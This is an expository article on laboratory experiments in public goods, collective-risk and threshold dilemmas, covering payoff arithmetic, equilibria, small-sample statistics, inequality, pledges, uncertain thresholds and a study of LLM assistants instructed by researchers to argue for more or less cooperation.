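# Laboratory Experiments on Coalition Formation and Collective-Risk Dilemmas

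## Public goods games and how cooperation is tested in a laboratory

Experiments on collective risk test whether people can act together to avert a loss that would fall on all of them, and experiments on coalition formation test whether people will voluntarily join binding agreements. The players are usually students, and they play for real money. Most of the experiments are based on the public goods game, in which each player chooses how much to give to a common fund that benefits everyone, including those who give nothing. Economists have run such games for more than forty years, and psychologists and biologists have since taken them up, often with climate treaties in mind. The rules are simple enough that researchers can calculate what a purely self-interested player would do and compare that with what people do.

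### The linear public goods game

In the standard version each of *n* players receives an endowment *w*, decides how much of it to give, and keeps the rest. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, write a player's payoff in the usual way:

payoff = *w* − own gift + *a* × (sum of all gifts)

The marginal per capita return, *a*, is the amount each player gets back from one unit that anyone gives to the common fund. Experimenters set *a* below 1, so that giving is a loss for the giver, and *n* times *a* above 1, so that it is a gain for the group.

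In one of the games that Kosfeld and colleagues ran, four players each had 20 points and could give points to a shared fund, which returned 0.4 points to every player for each point given. A player who gives one point therefore loses 0.6, whatever the other three do, while the group as a whole receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points. If nobody gives, everyone finishes with 20 points. If everyone gives everything, the fund holds 80 points and each player finishes with 0.4 × 80 = 32, an outcome all four would prefer.

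A player can do even better, however, by leaving the others to contribute. If one player keeps 20 points and the other three give theirs, the keeper finishes with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the givers with 24 each. A lone giver among three keepers finishes with 8, and the keepers with 28 each. Keeping the whole endowment therefore earns a player 12 points more than giving it, whether the others give (44 against 32) or keep (20 against 8). Economists use the term free riding for benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing.

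A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is for nobody to give anything. Everyone giving everything is not an equilibrium, because any one player could gain 12 points by keeping the money. The prediction is the same over several rounds if players are self-interested and know which round is the last. They will give nothing in the last round whatever happens in the round before, so they give nothing in that round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

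Real players contribute at first, though they may end up giving almost nothing. In the game just described, Kosfeld and colleagues found that people gave an average of 12.4 of their 20 points in the first round and 0.7 in the twentieth. With a return of 0.65, giving declined more slowly and averaged 12.4 points over all twenty rounds, compared with 5.0 with a return of 0.4. Many other repeated experiments have also found that people give more when the return is higher.

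That regularity seems to depend on repetition. In *No response to changes in marginal incentives in one-shot public good experiments*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2023) had 952 people make one decision each, with no feedback about anyone else. Doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 more than tripled the potential gain from full cooperation for a group with the same endowments, but made no significant difference to giving. Average cooperation stayed at around 40 percent, according to the University of Innsbruck's *One time cooperation decisions unaffected by increased benefits*. The theoretical prediction of zero giving is therefore inaccurate for a first encounter, though fairly accurate for the end of a long game with a low return. In any experiment that people play only once, the amount of practice they had beforehand also matters.

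### Prisoners' dilemmas and coordination games

The linear game is a kind of prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. A coordination game has several equilibria, and each player wants to cooperate if the others do. The difference is easiest to see with two players who can each give either all or nothing.

In a simple two-player game, each player has 20 points and either keeps them all or gives them all to a shared fund. The fund returns 0.75 points to each player for every point given. If both give, each gets 0.75 × 40 = 30. If only one gives, the giver gets 15 and the other 35. If neither gives, both keep 20. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each player gets 5 more points by keeping than by giving, whatever the other does. The game can also have a threshold, the total contribution needed to avert a shared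 loss. For example, both players could lose 10 points unless the fund reaches 40, which requires both to give.

| Choices | Payoffs without a threshold | Payoffs with a loss of 10 below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Both give | 30 and 30 | 30 and 30 |
| Only the first player gives | 15 and 35 | 5 and 25 |
| Neither gives | 20 and 20 | 10 and 10 |

With the threshold in place, a player who expects the other to give earns 30 by giving and 25 by keeping, and so prefers to give. A player who expects the other to keep earns 5 by giving and 10 by keeping, and so prefers to keep. The game now has two equilibria, one in which both give and one in which neither does, and both players prefer the first. The threshold makes each player's gift decisive, so free riding, which used to cost the free rider nothing, now brings on the loss.

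A player who keeps while the other gives earns 35 minus the loss, so giving is the better reply only if the loss exceeds 5 points. With a loss of 3, the game would remain a prisoners' dilemma even with a threshold. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) reaches a similar result in a theoretical model of countries cutting emissions. A treaty can easily coordinate the countries if everyone knows the threshold and the benefit of avoiding catastrophe far exceeds the cost, but treaties typically sustain only modest cuts when the net benefit is smaller.

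Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* that the collective-risk dilemma is a coordination game of this type. In this dilemma, players who jointly miss a contribution target are likely to lose what they kept. But a coordination game does not guarantee cooperation. In the table, a player who gives while the other keeps ends up with 5 points, the worst result available, and fear of that result alone may lead a player to keep the money.

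Talking beforehand can help here, even when nobody can enforce a promise. Suppose the first player promises to give, and the second believes the promise and gives. In the game with the threshold, the first player earns 30 by keeping the promise and 25 by breaking it, so the second player had good reason to believe it. Without the threshold, the first player still earns 30 by keeping the promise but 35 by breaking it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, note that earlier experiments fit this pattern. Communication often works in coordination games but is much less reliable in prisoners' dilemmas, where it works best face to face in small groups.

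### How an experiment runs

Barrett and Dannenberg's own experiment illustrates the method. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and seated them at linked computers, 20 to a session. The students read written instructions with worked numerical examples and answered control questions that tested whether they understood the rules. One question asked how many poker chips each of ten players must contribute, on average, for the group to reach 150. The experimenters checked everyone's answers before going on. After five practice rounds, each with a different set of partners, the software shuffled the students into groups of ten for the last time, and they played the game once for money.

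The players knew one another only by letters from A to J, which kept friendships, grudges and the fear of meeting someone afterwards from affecting their decisions. The instructions were also neutral, describing chips and a "joint project" without mentioning climate change, the reason for the study. Kosfeld and colleagues likewise avoided the words "organization" and "institution", and asked players whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute everything. With neutral wording, the results depend on the incentives and very little on players' views of climate policy. The results are also easier to apply to other problems with the same incentives, and Barrett and Dannenberg mention space debris, antibiotic resistance and fish stocks. However, neutral wording leaves out whatever people would feel about a real catastrophe.

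Cash payments give players a reason to think about their choices, whereas a generous answer on a questionnaire costs them nothing. The sums are modest. Kosfeld and colleagues' players earned an average of €23.90 for a session of about two hours. Experimenters also cannot easily take money from participants, so Barrett and Dannenberg gave each student a separate €20, which they could not spend on chips and which was enough to cover any loss in the game.

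Researchers identify causes by comparing treatments, which are versions of an experiment that differ in a single feature. Kosfeld and colleagues, for instance, ran the four-player game with and without a stage in which players could form a binding organisation, and each person took part in only one version. If researchers randomly assign people to versions, a difference in behaviour larger than chance would produce is evidence that the feature caused it.

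However, it is evidence about that feature in that particular game, and the rest of the design can matter a great deal. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game together, including group size, the number of rounds, the return and whether players could chat. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 participants to test what happens when players can pay to fine one another. Fines raised contributions on average wherever they measured the overall effect, from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment in the first wave of experiments. But after subtracting the cost of the fines, earnings rose in some versions and fell in others. In a second wave that repeated each version 8 to 12 times, fines cut the groups' efficiency (their earnings on a scale from no cooperation to full cooperation) by 44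 percent in one setting and raised it by 29 percent in another. Whether players could communicate was the best single predictor of whether fines helped or hurt earnings.

The 73 percent average for games without fines is far above the 25 percent that players in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment gave over twenty rounds with a return of 0.4. Some settings in the larger study allowed chat, and some placed everyone's money in the fund at the start and let players withdraw it. The level of cooperation in one laboratory game therefore does not reliably predict the level elsewhere. Differences between treatments of the same game are more reliable, though they can reverse when the setting changes, as the effect of fines did.

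### Why researchers count groups

For most questions about cooperation, the sample size that matters is the number of groups rather than the number of participants, because group members influence one another. Suppose that one of four players stops giving in the third round. The other three notice that the fund has shrunk, and some of them stop too. One person's decision then appears in the data as several people giving less for many rounds, and a researcher who treated each of those choices as separate evidence would count the same event repeatedly. In Kosfeld and colleagues' plain public goods game with a return of 0.4, 40 people made 800 contribution decisions but formed only 10 groups, so the study's statistical tests use group averages. The same applies to a game that people play only once if they exchange messages first. Struwe and colleagues could treat every person as an independent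 observation only because their participants learned nothing about one another before deciding.

Barrett and Dannenberg had ten groups in each treatment, as many experiments of this type do, which is too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If 8 of 10 groups avert the loss, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. If 5 of 10 succeed, it runs from about 19 to 81 percent. Even if all 10 succeed, the true rate could still be 70 percent.

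Comparisons between treatments have the same problem. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, the difference between 8 successes in 10 groups and 3 in 10 is not quite significant (the probability is about 7 percent), while the difference between 8 and 2 is. Experiments with ten groups per treatment can therefore detect a collapse of cooperation but will often miss a moderate change, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that two such treatments are alike.

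Averages are somewhat more informative than a count of successes, because they distinguish a group that misses its target by one chip from a group that gives nothing. Even so, a difference between treatments must be much larger to be detected reliably than in experiments on independent individuals. Struwe and colleagues planned their samples to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which takes nearly 80 observations per treatment. With ten observations per treatment, the difference must be about 1.3 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. Larger experiments are possible, but each extra observation in a ten-player game requires recruiting and paying ten more people.

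### From players to states

Students are not governments, and some later experiments used professional negotiators instead. The games are used to study treaties because the players, like countries, have no outsider to enforce cooperation. Within a country, a court can enforce a contract, and such enforcement is enough to solve a prisoners' dilemma even if the players meet only once. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that sovereignty removes this remedy between countries. No state has to negotiate, sign or ratify a treaty. A state that ratifies one takes on a legal duty, but no institution can make it comply, and the International Court of Justice can do little more than apply pressure.

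An agreement between states must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. This requirement can keep the coalition, the group of players who join an agreement, much smaller than the full group. Anonymous players in a laboratory face the same constraint when they can make promises that nobody can enforce. If they fail to cooperate when the rules are clear and the stakes are a few euros, incentives alone may be enough to explain why states fail, without assuming that their diplomats are incompetent. Success in the laboratory is harder to interpret, since real negotiators also face domestic politics, unequal power and disputes about the facts.

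Companies and governments developing AI may also face a threshold, a level of capability beyond which a system could cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows where it is. The question is whether they could agree to stay below it despite this uncertainty, and what kind of agreement would give them a reason to comply.

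## Reaching a known target: risk, unequal wealth and communication

### The collective-risk game

Manfred Milinski, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, and his colleagues gave the collective-risk dilemma its usual laboratory form in 2008 in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Researchers have since reused the game many times, with ten players instead of six, delayed rewards, or elected representatives, as in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016). *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes the original rules, then adds unequal wealth and pledges.

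In an experiment by Milinski and his colleagues, groups of six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they simultaneously give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund, and then see each player's contribution listed under a pseudonym. The target is €120, an average of €2 per player per round. If the fund reaches it, the players keep whatever they have not given. If the fund falls short, they lose all their savings with a probability they know from the start. This probability is 90, 50 or 10 percent, with ten groups at each level. Contributions are not refunded, and exceeding the target brings no extra benefit.

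A fair sharer gives €2 in every round, for a total of €20, and a free rider gives nothing. If one free rider plays with five fair sharers, the fund reaches only €100 and the group misses the target. The players' expected earnings are then as follows.

| Chance of loss | Six fair sharers, each | Six free riders, each | One free rider among five fair sharers | Each fair sharer in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
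| 90% | €20 | €4 | €4 | €2 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | €20 | €10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | €36 | €18 |

When the risk of loss is 90 percent, each player keeps €16 more on average by reaching the target than by giving nothing. At 50 percent, the average payoffs are equal, although a player who dislikes risk will prefer the certain €20. At 10 percent, the group does better on average by ignoring the target. A self-interested, risk-neutral player would pay at most €4 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing €40, so six such players would raise at most €24 in total.

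Players are still tempted to free ride even at a 90 percent risk of loss. If five players give €24 each, they reach the target without the sixth, who keeps €40 while they keep €16 each. This is unfair to the five, but €16 is still four times what they could expect if everyone gave nothing.

### Near misses

Of the ten groups at each risk level, five reached the target at 90 percent risk, one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. Groups contributed an average total of €118.2, €92.2 and €73.0, respectively. Success rose with the risk, as predicted in the table, but some of the difference could be due to chance. If risk had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between 90 and 50 percent risk would occur about 14 percent of the time by Fisher's exact test, and the gap between 90 and 10 percent about 3 percent of the time.

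However, the players did not follow the table closely. At 10 percent risk, they gave about €12 each towards a target that was not worth reaching. At 90 percent, half the groups narrowly missed a target that was well worth reaching. A near miss is the worst outcome for a group, because its members give almost as much as the target requires and still risk losing what they have left. At 90 percent risk, a member's expected earnings are €4 if nobody gives, about €2 if the fund stops at €118, and €20 if it reaches €120. The nine groups that failed at 50 percent risk gave roughly €89 on average, which left each member with an expected €12.60, compared with €20 if nobody had given anything.

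Near misses are surprising because the incentive to finish becomes stronger as the target approaches. Players cannot recover money already in the fund. A player who has given €18 and can complete the target with a last €2 keeps €20 for certain. Refusing leaves €22 at risk, worth an average of €2.20 at 90 percent risk and €19.80 at 10 percent, still less than €20. But players may disagree about who should pay. Tavoni and colleagues describe a group with €108 in the fund after nine rounds, in which four players give €2 each and the other two must find the remaining €4. Each would like the other to pay it. If both have €22 left and one pays the whole €4, they finish with €18 and €22. If neither pays, each can expect €11 at 50 percent risk.

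Groups often create this problem by starting slowly. Milinski and Innocenti (2026), in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, repeated the 90 percent game in pounds with 30 groups in Nottingham. Until round 8, the groups gave less than the £12 per round they needed. Most still reached the target because some members made up for what others failed to give. In one group, four of the six players gave less than their share, and the group succeeded only because one of the others gave £28 and the other gave all £40 they had.

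Across all versions of Milinski and Innocenti's game, 190 of 540 players gave less than £20 in total. Milinski and Innocenti call them extortioners because their refusal to pay forces the others to choose between covering for them and losing everything. A player's first-round contribution predicted their total fairly well (correlation about 0.6), so much of this behaviour seems to be a stable habit rather than a reaction to events. The Max Planck Society's press release *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) goes further, describing such people as a fixed type whom nobody can discipline. The experiment did not test that, since players could not fine one another or even talk. Groups with more low givers also failed more often, but part of that link follows from the definition, since a group can miss the £120 target only if at least one member gives less than £20.

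### Unequal wealth and pledges

Tavoni and colleagues kept the risk at 50 percent and had the computer play the first three rounds. In the equal groups it took €2 per round from everyone. In the unequal groups it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the "poor" with €28 and the "rich" with €40. Both kinds of group had €36 in the fund when the players took over. In half of the groups of each kind, players also announced non-binding pledges for the remaining rounds, after round 3 and again after round 7.

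The forced start changed the incentives. In the equal groups, giving nothing more was now worth €17 on average, against €20 for reaching the target in equal shares. That may be why five of ten equal groups without pledges succeeded, compared with only one in ten at the same risk in 2008. In the unequal groups, a flat €2 from everyone in each remaining round would leave the rich with €26 but offer the poor no gain, since they would finish with €14, the same amount they could expect if they gave nothing more. If the rich gave €3 per round and the poor €1, the two would finish almost level, the rich with €19 and the poor with €21.

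Without pledges, 5 of 10 equal groups and 2 of 10 unequal groups reached the target. With pledges, 7 equal groups and 6 unequal groups did. Most players meant what they announced. After the second pledge, the unequal groups promised an average of €32.6 for the last three rounds and gave €31.8, while the equal groups promised €29.6 and gave €30.0. This fits the argument that promises are credible in a coordination game.

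Tavoni and colleagues write that communication increased success "dramatically", which is stronger than their counts support. Across equal and unequal groups, 13 of 20 succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. The evidence for an effect of inequality is weaker still, since 12 of 20 equal groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 20 unequal groups.

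Unequal groups that failed still raised €95.5 on average without pledges and €88 with them, compared with €70 and €62.7 in equal groups that failed. Inequality therefore seems to have left people willing to pay but unable to agree on who should. In successful unequal groups, the rich gave enough to cancel the difference in starting wealth. In failing ones, the rich gave €12.83 each over the whole game and the poor gave €18.17, including the €12 the computer had taken from them. This difference appeared in the first free round, when rich players gave €3.17 on average in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that later failed. Early generosity may have caused the success by reassuring the other players, or those groups may simply have had more generous people. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor and 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should have given more.

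Later experiments have not settled whether unequal wealth makes a known target harder to reach. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, ran a larger test with 510 students and also review two others, by Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) and by Brown and Kroll (2017). The share of groups that reached the target was:

| Experiment | Equal wealth | Unequal wealth |
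|---|---|---|
| Tavoni and colleagues, no pledges | 50% | 20% |
| Tavoni and colleagues, pledges | 70% | 60% |
| Burton-Chellew and colleagues | 87% | 62% |
| Brown and Kroll | 60% | 70% |
| Waichman and colleagues | 38% | 57% |

Waichman and colleagues gave half the players €48 and half €32, with no forced rounds. Groups that missed the target faced a two-thirds chance of losing three-quarters of their savings, so giving nothing again cost half the savings on average. In successful unequal groups, the richer players contributed 61% of the total and the poorer players 39%, almost exactly in proportion to wealth. Perhaps this rule is easier to agree on when nobody has already paid. In Tavoni and colleagues' game, the poor were poor because they had already contributed, which gave the two sides a reason to disagree.

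People can also differ in what they stand to lose. In another version of the experiment, Waichman and colleagues gave everyone €40 but set the possible loss at 90 percent of savings for half the players and 60 percent for the rest. Of these groups, 14 of 21 succeeded, against 8 of 21 when all players faced the same possible loss (p = 0.06), and the two types of player shared the cost almost equally. Waichman and colleagues conclude that such differences may help cooperation. They may be right, but the comparison depends on an unusually low success rate in the identical groups, and 8 successes in 21 are compatible with a true rate from about 18 to 62 percent.

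In the harshest combination, the poor are also more vulnerable. Waichman and colleagues calculated that giving nothing was then the only equilibrium for players who were not extremely averse to risk, yet 13 of 22 groups reached the target. In the experiment by Burton-Chellew and colleagues, by contrast, cooperation collapsed when the poor faced a higher risk of loss than the rich, because the rich gave proportionally less. One difference is that Burton-Chellew and colleagues varied the chance of a loss, while Waichman and colleagues varied its size. Rich players who will probably escape the disaster may feel less need to prevent it than those who would be hit along with the poor but lose a smaller share.

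The largest recent experiment on inequality does suggest that it is harmful. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, tested over 1,600 people in groups of two and four, in games with and without a threshold. In the games with a threshold, unequal endowments lowered total earnings. In one version, two players had 36 and 12 units per round, and each received 20 more if they jointly gave 24. If they gave in proportion to wealth, the rich player would finish with 38, barely more than the 36 they would have by giving nothing, and the poor player with 26. If they gave equal amounts, they would finish with 44 and 20. Both rules leave both players better off than no agreement, but each player has good reason to consider a different rule fair. This game offered a reward rather than protection from a loss, and its inequality was three to one,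 twice the ratio that Waichman and colleagues used.

### Intermediate targets

A distant deadline lets people postpone giving, so an earlier target with its own penalty might help. Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 57 groups of six, again with a final target of €120 and a 90 percent risk. Rich players had €40 to spend and a separate €60 they could lose if the group failed, while poor players had €20 and €30. Some groups also had a halfway target of €60 by round 5. If they missed it, each of the five remaining rounds carried a 20 percent chance that everyone would lose a tenth of their money.

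Without the halfway target, every all-rich group succeeded, about 60 percent of mixed groups did, and no all-poor group did. The six players in an all-poor group had €20 each, or €120 in total, so they could reach the target only if everyone gave everything. Each would then keep their €30, compared with an expected €23 from giving nothing, but the group would miss the target if a single player held back €2.

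With the halfway target, groups gave more in the first five rounds, and rich players in mixed groups made up for whatever poor players did not give, which they had not done without it. Giving fell back after round 5. Two-thirds of mixed groups and 3 of 9 poor groups reached the final target, improvements small enough to be due to chance. The halfway target clearly helped groups reach the halfway mark, but it helped much less with the final target.

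Milinski and Innocenti have since tested the idea with more groups and more frequent penalties. They compared their 30 groups with no interim dates with 60 that had to be on schedule after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each missed date cost every member £1 in half of these 60 groups, while in the other half the penalties rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16. Staying on schedule cost nothing extra, since the money counted towards the final target, but only 9 of the 30 groups with the small penalty and 12 of the 30 with the rising one met all four dates. Giving rose just before each date and dropped afterwards. The groups with dates reached the final target about as often as those without.

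The rising penalty could also make the target harder to reach. A group that missed every deadline lost £29 of each member's £40 and could no longer afford the target. The four groups that paid both of the largest penalties all failed. Because the penalties were the same for everyone, a member who gave little lost no more to them than the members who had made up the shortfall. The experiment did not test intermediate targets that penalised only the members who were behind.

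### Risk and social norms

In most of these experiments people play for about an hour, which leaves little time for customs to form. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, had 286 people in Spain play one round a day for 28 days, in groups of six that the software reshuffled daily. Each person received 100 points per round, and a group had to contribute 300 points in total to avoid the risk of losing that day's savings. Some participants faced a 90 percent risk for the first 14 rounds and a 60 percent risk for the rest, while others faced the reverse order.

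Groups reached the target 75 percent of the time when the risk was 90 percent and 48 percent of the time when it was 60 percent. Self-interest alone might produce this difference, since a player who gave an average share kept 50 points, while a player in a group that gave nothing could expect 10 points at the higher risk and 40 at the lower. To look for other causes, Szekely and colleagues asked players what they expected others to give and what they thought others believed one ought to give. They also asked players to commit in advance to a contribution for each possible situation. Players gave 33.9 points when most of the group gave under 50 and thought that acceptable. They gave 43.6 when the others gave at least 50 but did not think one should, and 48.7 when the others gave less than 50 but thought one should give at least that much. Other people's opinions therefore affected contributions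 more than their actions did.

High risk also had a lasting effect, as contributions rose at once when the risk went up but fell only slowly when it went down. A norm might explain this slow decline, which immediate self-interest does not. Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, repeated the whole experiment with 293 new people in June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Giving and success rates were much the same, and the links between norms and giving generally held. The replication is reassuring because daily reshuffling lets behaviour spread between groups, which probably made the original margins of error too narrow.

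### Persuasion by AI assistants

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested an outside attempt to change a group's behaviour. The experiment involved 1,283 people, recruited online, in 307 games, usually with five players each. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and could give any number of them. If the group gave less than an average of 6 tokens per player, everyone had an 80 percent chance of losing that round's savings. A player who gave a fair share of 6 therefore kept 4 tokens if the group reached the target, compared with an expected 2 if nobody gave.

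In some groups, players simply chose how much to give. In others, players made a first choice, then either read a fixed message in favour of giving or chatted for at least 30 seconds with an assistant based on a large language model, and then made a final choice. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue either for giving more or for giving less. In half of the AI versions, the assistant also tailored its arguments to the player's answers in an earlier test of how they divide money between themselves and others.

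| Version | Rounds in which the group met the target (of 5) | Average gift (tokens) | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI, general | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI, general | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative assistant had a clear effect in the first round, strongest in its tailored form, but the effect then faded. The selfish assistant's harmful effect was larger than the cooperative assistant's benefit and lasted all five rounds. Players with the selfish assistant earned about a quarter less than players without an assistant. Everyone in a group had the same kind of assistant, so when they all followed the advice to keep more, the group missed the target.

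Møller and colleagues infer that AI may entrench selfishness more easily than cooperation, but their design exaggerates the contrast. Groups without an assistant already succeeded in three-quarters of rounds, which left more room for decline than for improvement. These groups also gave only 0.3 tokens more than the required average, so a small drop was enough to push many groups below the target. The selfish assistant also suggested bigger changes, typically a cut of two or three tokens, while the cooperative one suggested adding about one. A fairer comparison would start from groups that succeed half the time and have both assistants suggest changes of the same size.

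A pledge tells the rest of the group what a player intends to do, and players in this kind of game mainly need to know whether the others will give. A private conversation with the cooperative assistant can change one player's mind, but the other four learn nothing from it until the round is over.

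## Why an unknown threshold breaks cooperation

In the threshold games described so far, players knew exactly how much their group had to raise. Real thresholds are rarely known so precisely. Biologists may be confident that a fish stock will collapse below some size without knowing that size. Barrett and Dannenberg cite an estimate that the large polar ice sheets have a critical threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric carbon dioxide, a range too wide to give negotiators a clear target.

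Their 2012 experiment tested how this kind of ignorance affects cooperation. Some groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, some knew only the threshold, some knew only the size of the loss, and some knew neither. Not knowing the size of the loss did not visibly reduce cooperation. Not knowing the threshold cut contributions roughly in half, and none of the groups in that position averted the loss. The game's payoffs explain both results.

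### Cheap chips and costly chips

Ten players start with €31 each, of which €20 is reserved to cover losses. The other €11 is enough to buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten costly chips at €1 each, and players keep whatever they do not spend. Each chip given to the group pays every player €0.05. If the group gives fewer chips than the threshold, every player loses €15.

payoff = 31 − cost of own chips + 0.05 × (all chips given) − 15 if the total is below the threshold

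The cheap chips represent ordinary emission cuts, and the costly chips represent removing carbon dioxide from the air. The €0.05 represents the benefit of slowing gradual climate change, and the €15 represents the damage from a sudden catastrophe.

Without the catastrophe, this would be an ordinary public goods game. Each chip given returns €0.05 to its giver and €0.50 to the group, including the giver. A cheap chip costs its giver a net €0.05 but leaves the group €0.40 better off, while a costly chip costs twice what the group gets back. The group would earn the most by giving all 100 cheap chips and no costly ones, leaving each player with €35. Self-interested players would give nothing and finish with €31 each. Costly chips are worth giving only to avert the catastrophe, and the experimenters set the threshold too high for cheap chips alone to reach.

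### What one player's chips are worth

Suppose first that everyone knows the threshold is 150. If each player gives 15 chips, ten cheap and five costly, the group just reaches the threshold and everyone finishes with €32.50. A player who drops out alone saves €6 on chips, but the total falls to 135, the group misses the threshold and the dropout finishes with €22.75. Nobody gains by dropping out, so giving 15 each is a Nash equilibrium. Giving nothing is another, because no single player can supply 150 chips, and it leaves everyone with €16. The players therefore face a coordination game. The €15 loss for missing the threshold is much larger than needed to keep a self-interested player in. Dropping out saves €6 and gives up €0.75 in returns, so any loss above €5.25 would be enough.

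Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and the players learn it only after they have given. A group that gives 120 chips has a 20 percent chance of meeting the threshold, and a group that gives 150 has a 50 percent chance.

| What every player gives | Payoff if the threshold is 150 | Expected payoff if it is between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
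| Nothing | €16 | €16 |
| 10 cheap chips | €20 | €20 |
| 10 cheap and 5 costly chips | €32.50 | €25 |
| 10 cheap and 10 costly chips | €30 | €30 |

The group now does best by giving all 200 chips, which removes the risk entirely. But if everyone else does so, a player who withholds their ten costly chips saves €10. The total falls to 190, which costs that player €0.50 in returns and creates a 10 percent chance of losing €15, an average loss of €1.50. The player can therefore expect €38 instead of €30.

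Players face the same temptation at any total between 100 and 200. One more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the usual €0.05. A costly chip is worth €2 to the ten players together but only €0.20 to the person who pays €1 for it. If nobody gives costly chips, the total cannot exceed 100 and catastrophe is certain. Cheap chips then do not reduce the risk, so they are not worth their price to a self-interested player either. The only equilibrium is for nobody to give anything, and the game becomes a prisoners' dilemma.

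Uncertainty about the threshold thus raises what the group ought to give from 150 chips to 200, and lowers what self-interested players will give from 150 to nothing. Barrett derived both effects in a theoretical model of countries cutting emissions. Countries that know the threshold have a strong reason not to fall short of it, because even a small shortfall causes the whole catastrophe. Uncertainty weakens that reason, because the same shortfall then makes catastrophe only slightly more likely.

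Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. The 150th chip still prevents an average loss of €15. A player who cares only about average earnings should behave as if the loss were known to be €15.

### The 2012 experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four treatments, each with ten groups of ten players. Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding. When the threshold, the loss or both were uncertain, a volunteer spun a computerised wheel to set them after the players had contributed.

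| Treatment | Mean proposal for the group | Mean total pledged | Mean total given | Lowest and highest total | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss known | 151.9 | 147 | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the loss uncertain | 149.1 | 144 | 155.5 | 152 and 161 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the threshold uncertain | 166.3 | 158 | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167.0 | 155 | 79.9 | 44 and 120 | 0 of 10 |

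All 20 groups that did not know the threshold failed to avoid catastrophe, and bad luck on the wheel had little to do with it. Sixteen of them gave too little to have any chance of success, and the best of the other four had a 20 percent chance. When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, and in each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than he or she had pledged. Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference this large, even with so few groups.

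The finding that uncertainty about the size of the loss does not harm cooperation has weaker support. All ten groups succeeded, but ten is a small sample. The test was also easy, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was nearly twice the €5.25 needed to make dropping out unprofitable. Players therefore had the same reason to contribute whatever the loss turned out to be. A range that included losses below €5.25 would have been a harder test, particularly for players who hoped for a small loss.

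The treatments also differ in more than uncertainty. A group is safe with 150 chips if the threshold is known but needs all 200 if it is unknown. Reaching 200 requires every player to give everything. Perhaps some players thought this was too much to ask, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the groups stopped at about 80 chips rather than 150 or 160. The 2014 experiment was a cleaner test because it made the threshold uncertain without changing the safe total as much.

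The success rate with a known threshold was high, whereas only half of the groups in the 2008 game by Milinski and his colleagues reached their target, even at a 90 percent risk of loss. Barrett thinks the main reason for the difference is almost certainly that Milinski's players could not communicate. That is plausible, although the two games also differ in group size, practice and the number of rounds.

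### What players promised and what they gave

Players who knew the threshold used their announcements to settle on a plan. Eighty-three percent proposed a total of exactly 150 when the loss was also known, and 94 percent did when it was uncertain. In both treatments, 98 percent of players gave at least as much as they had pledged. Those who departed from their pledges usually gave a little more, and the reason they mentioned most often was to make up for anyone who might fall short.

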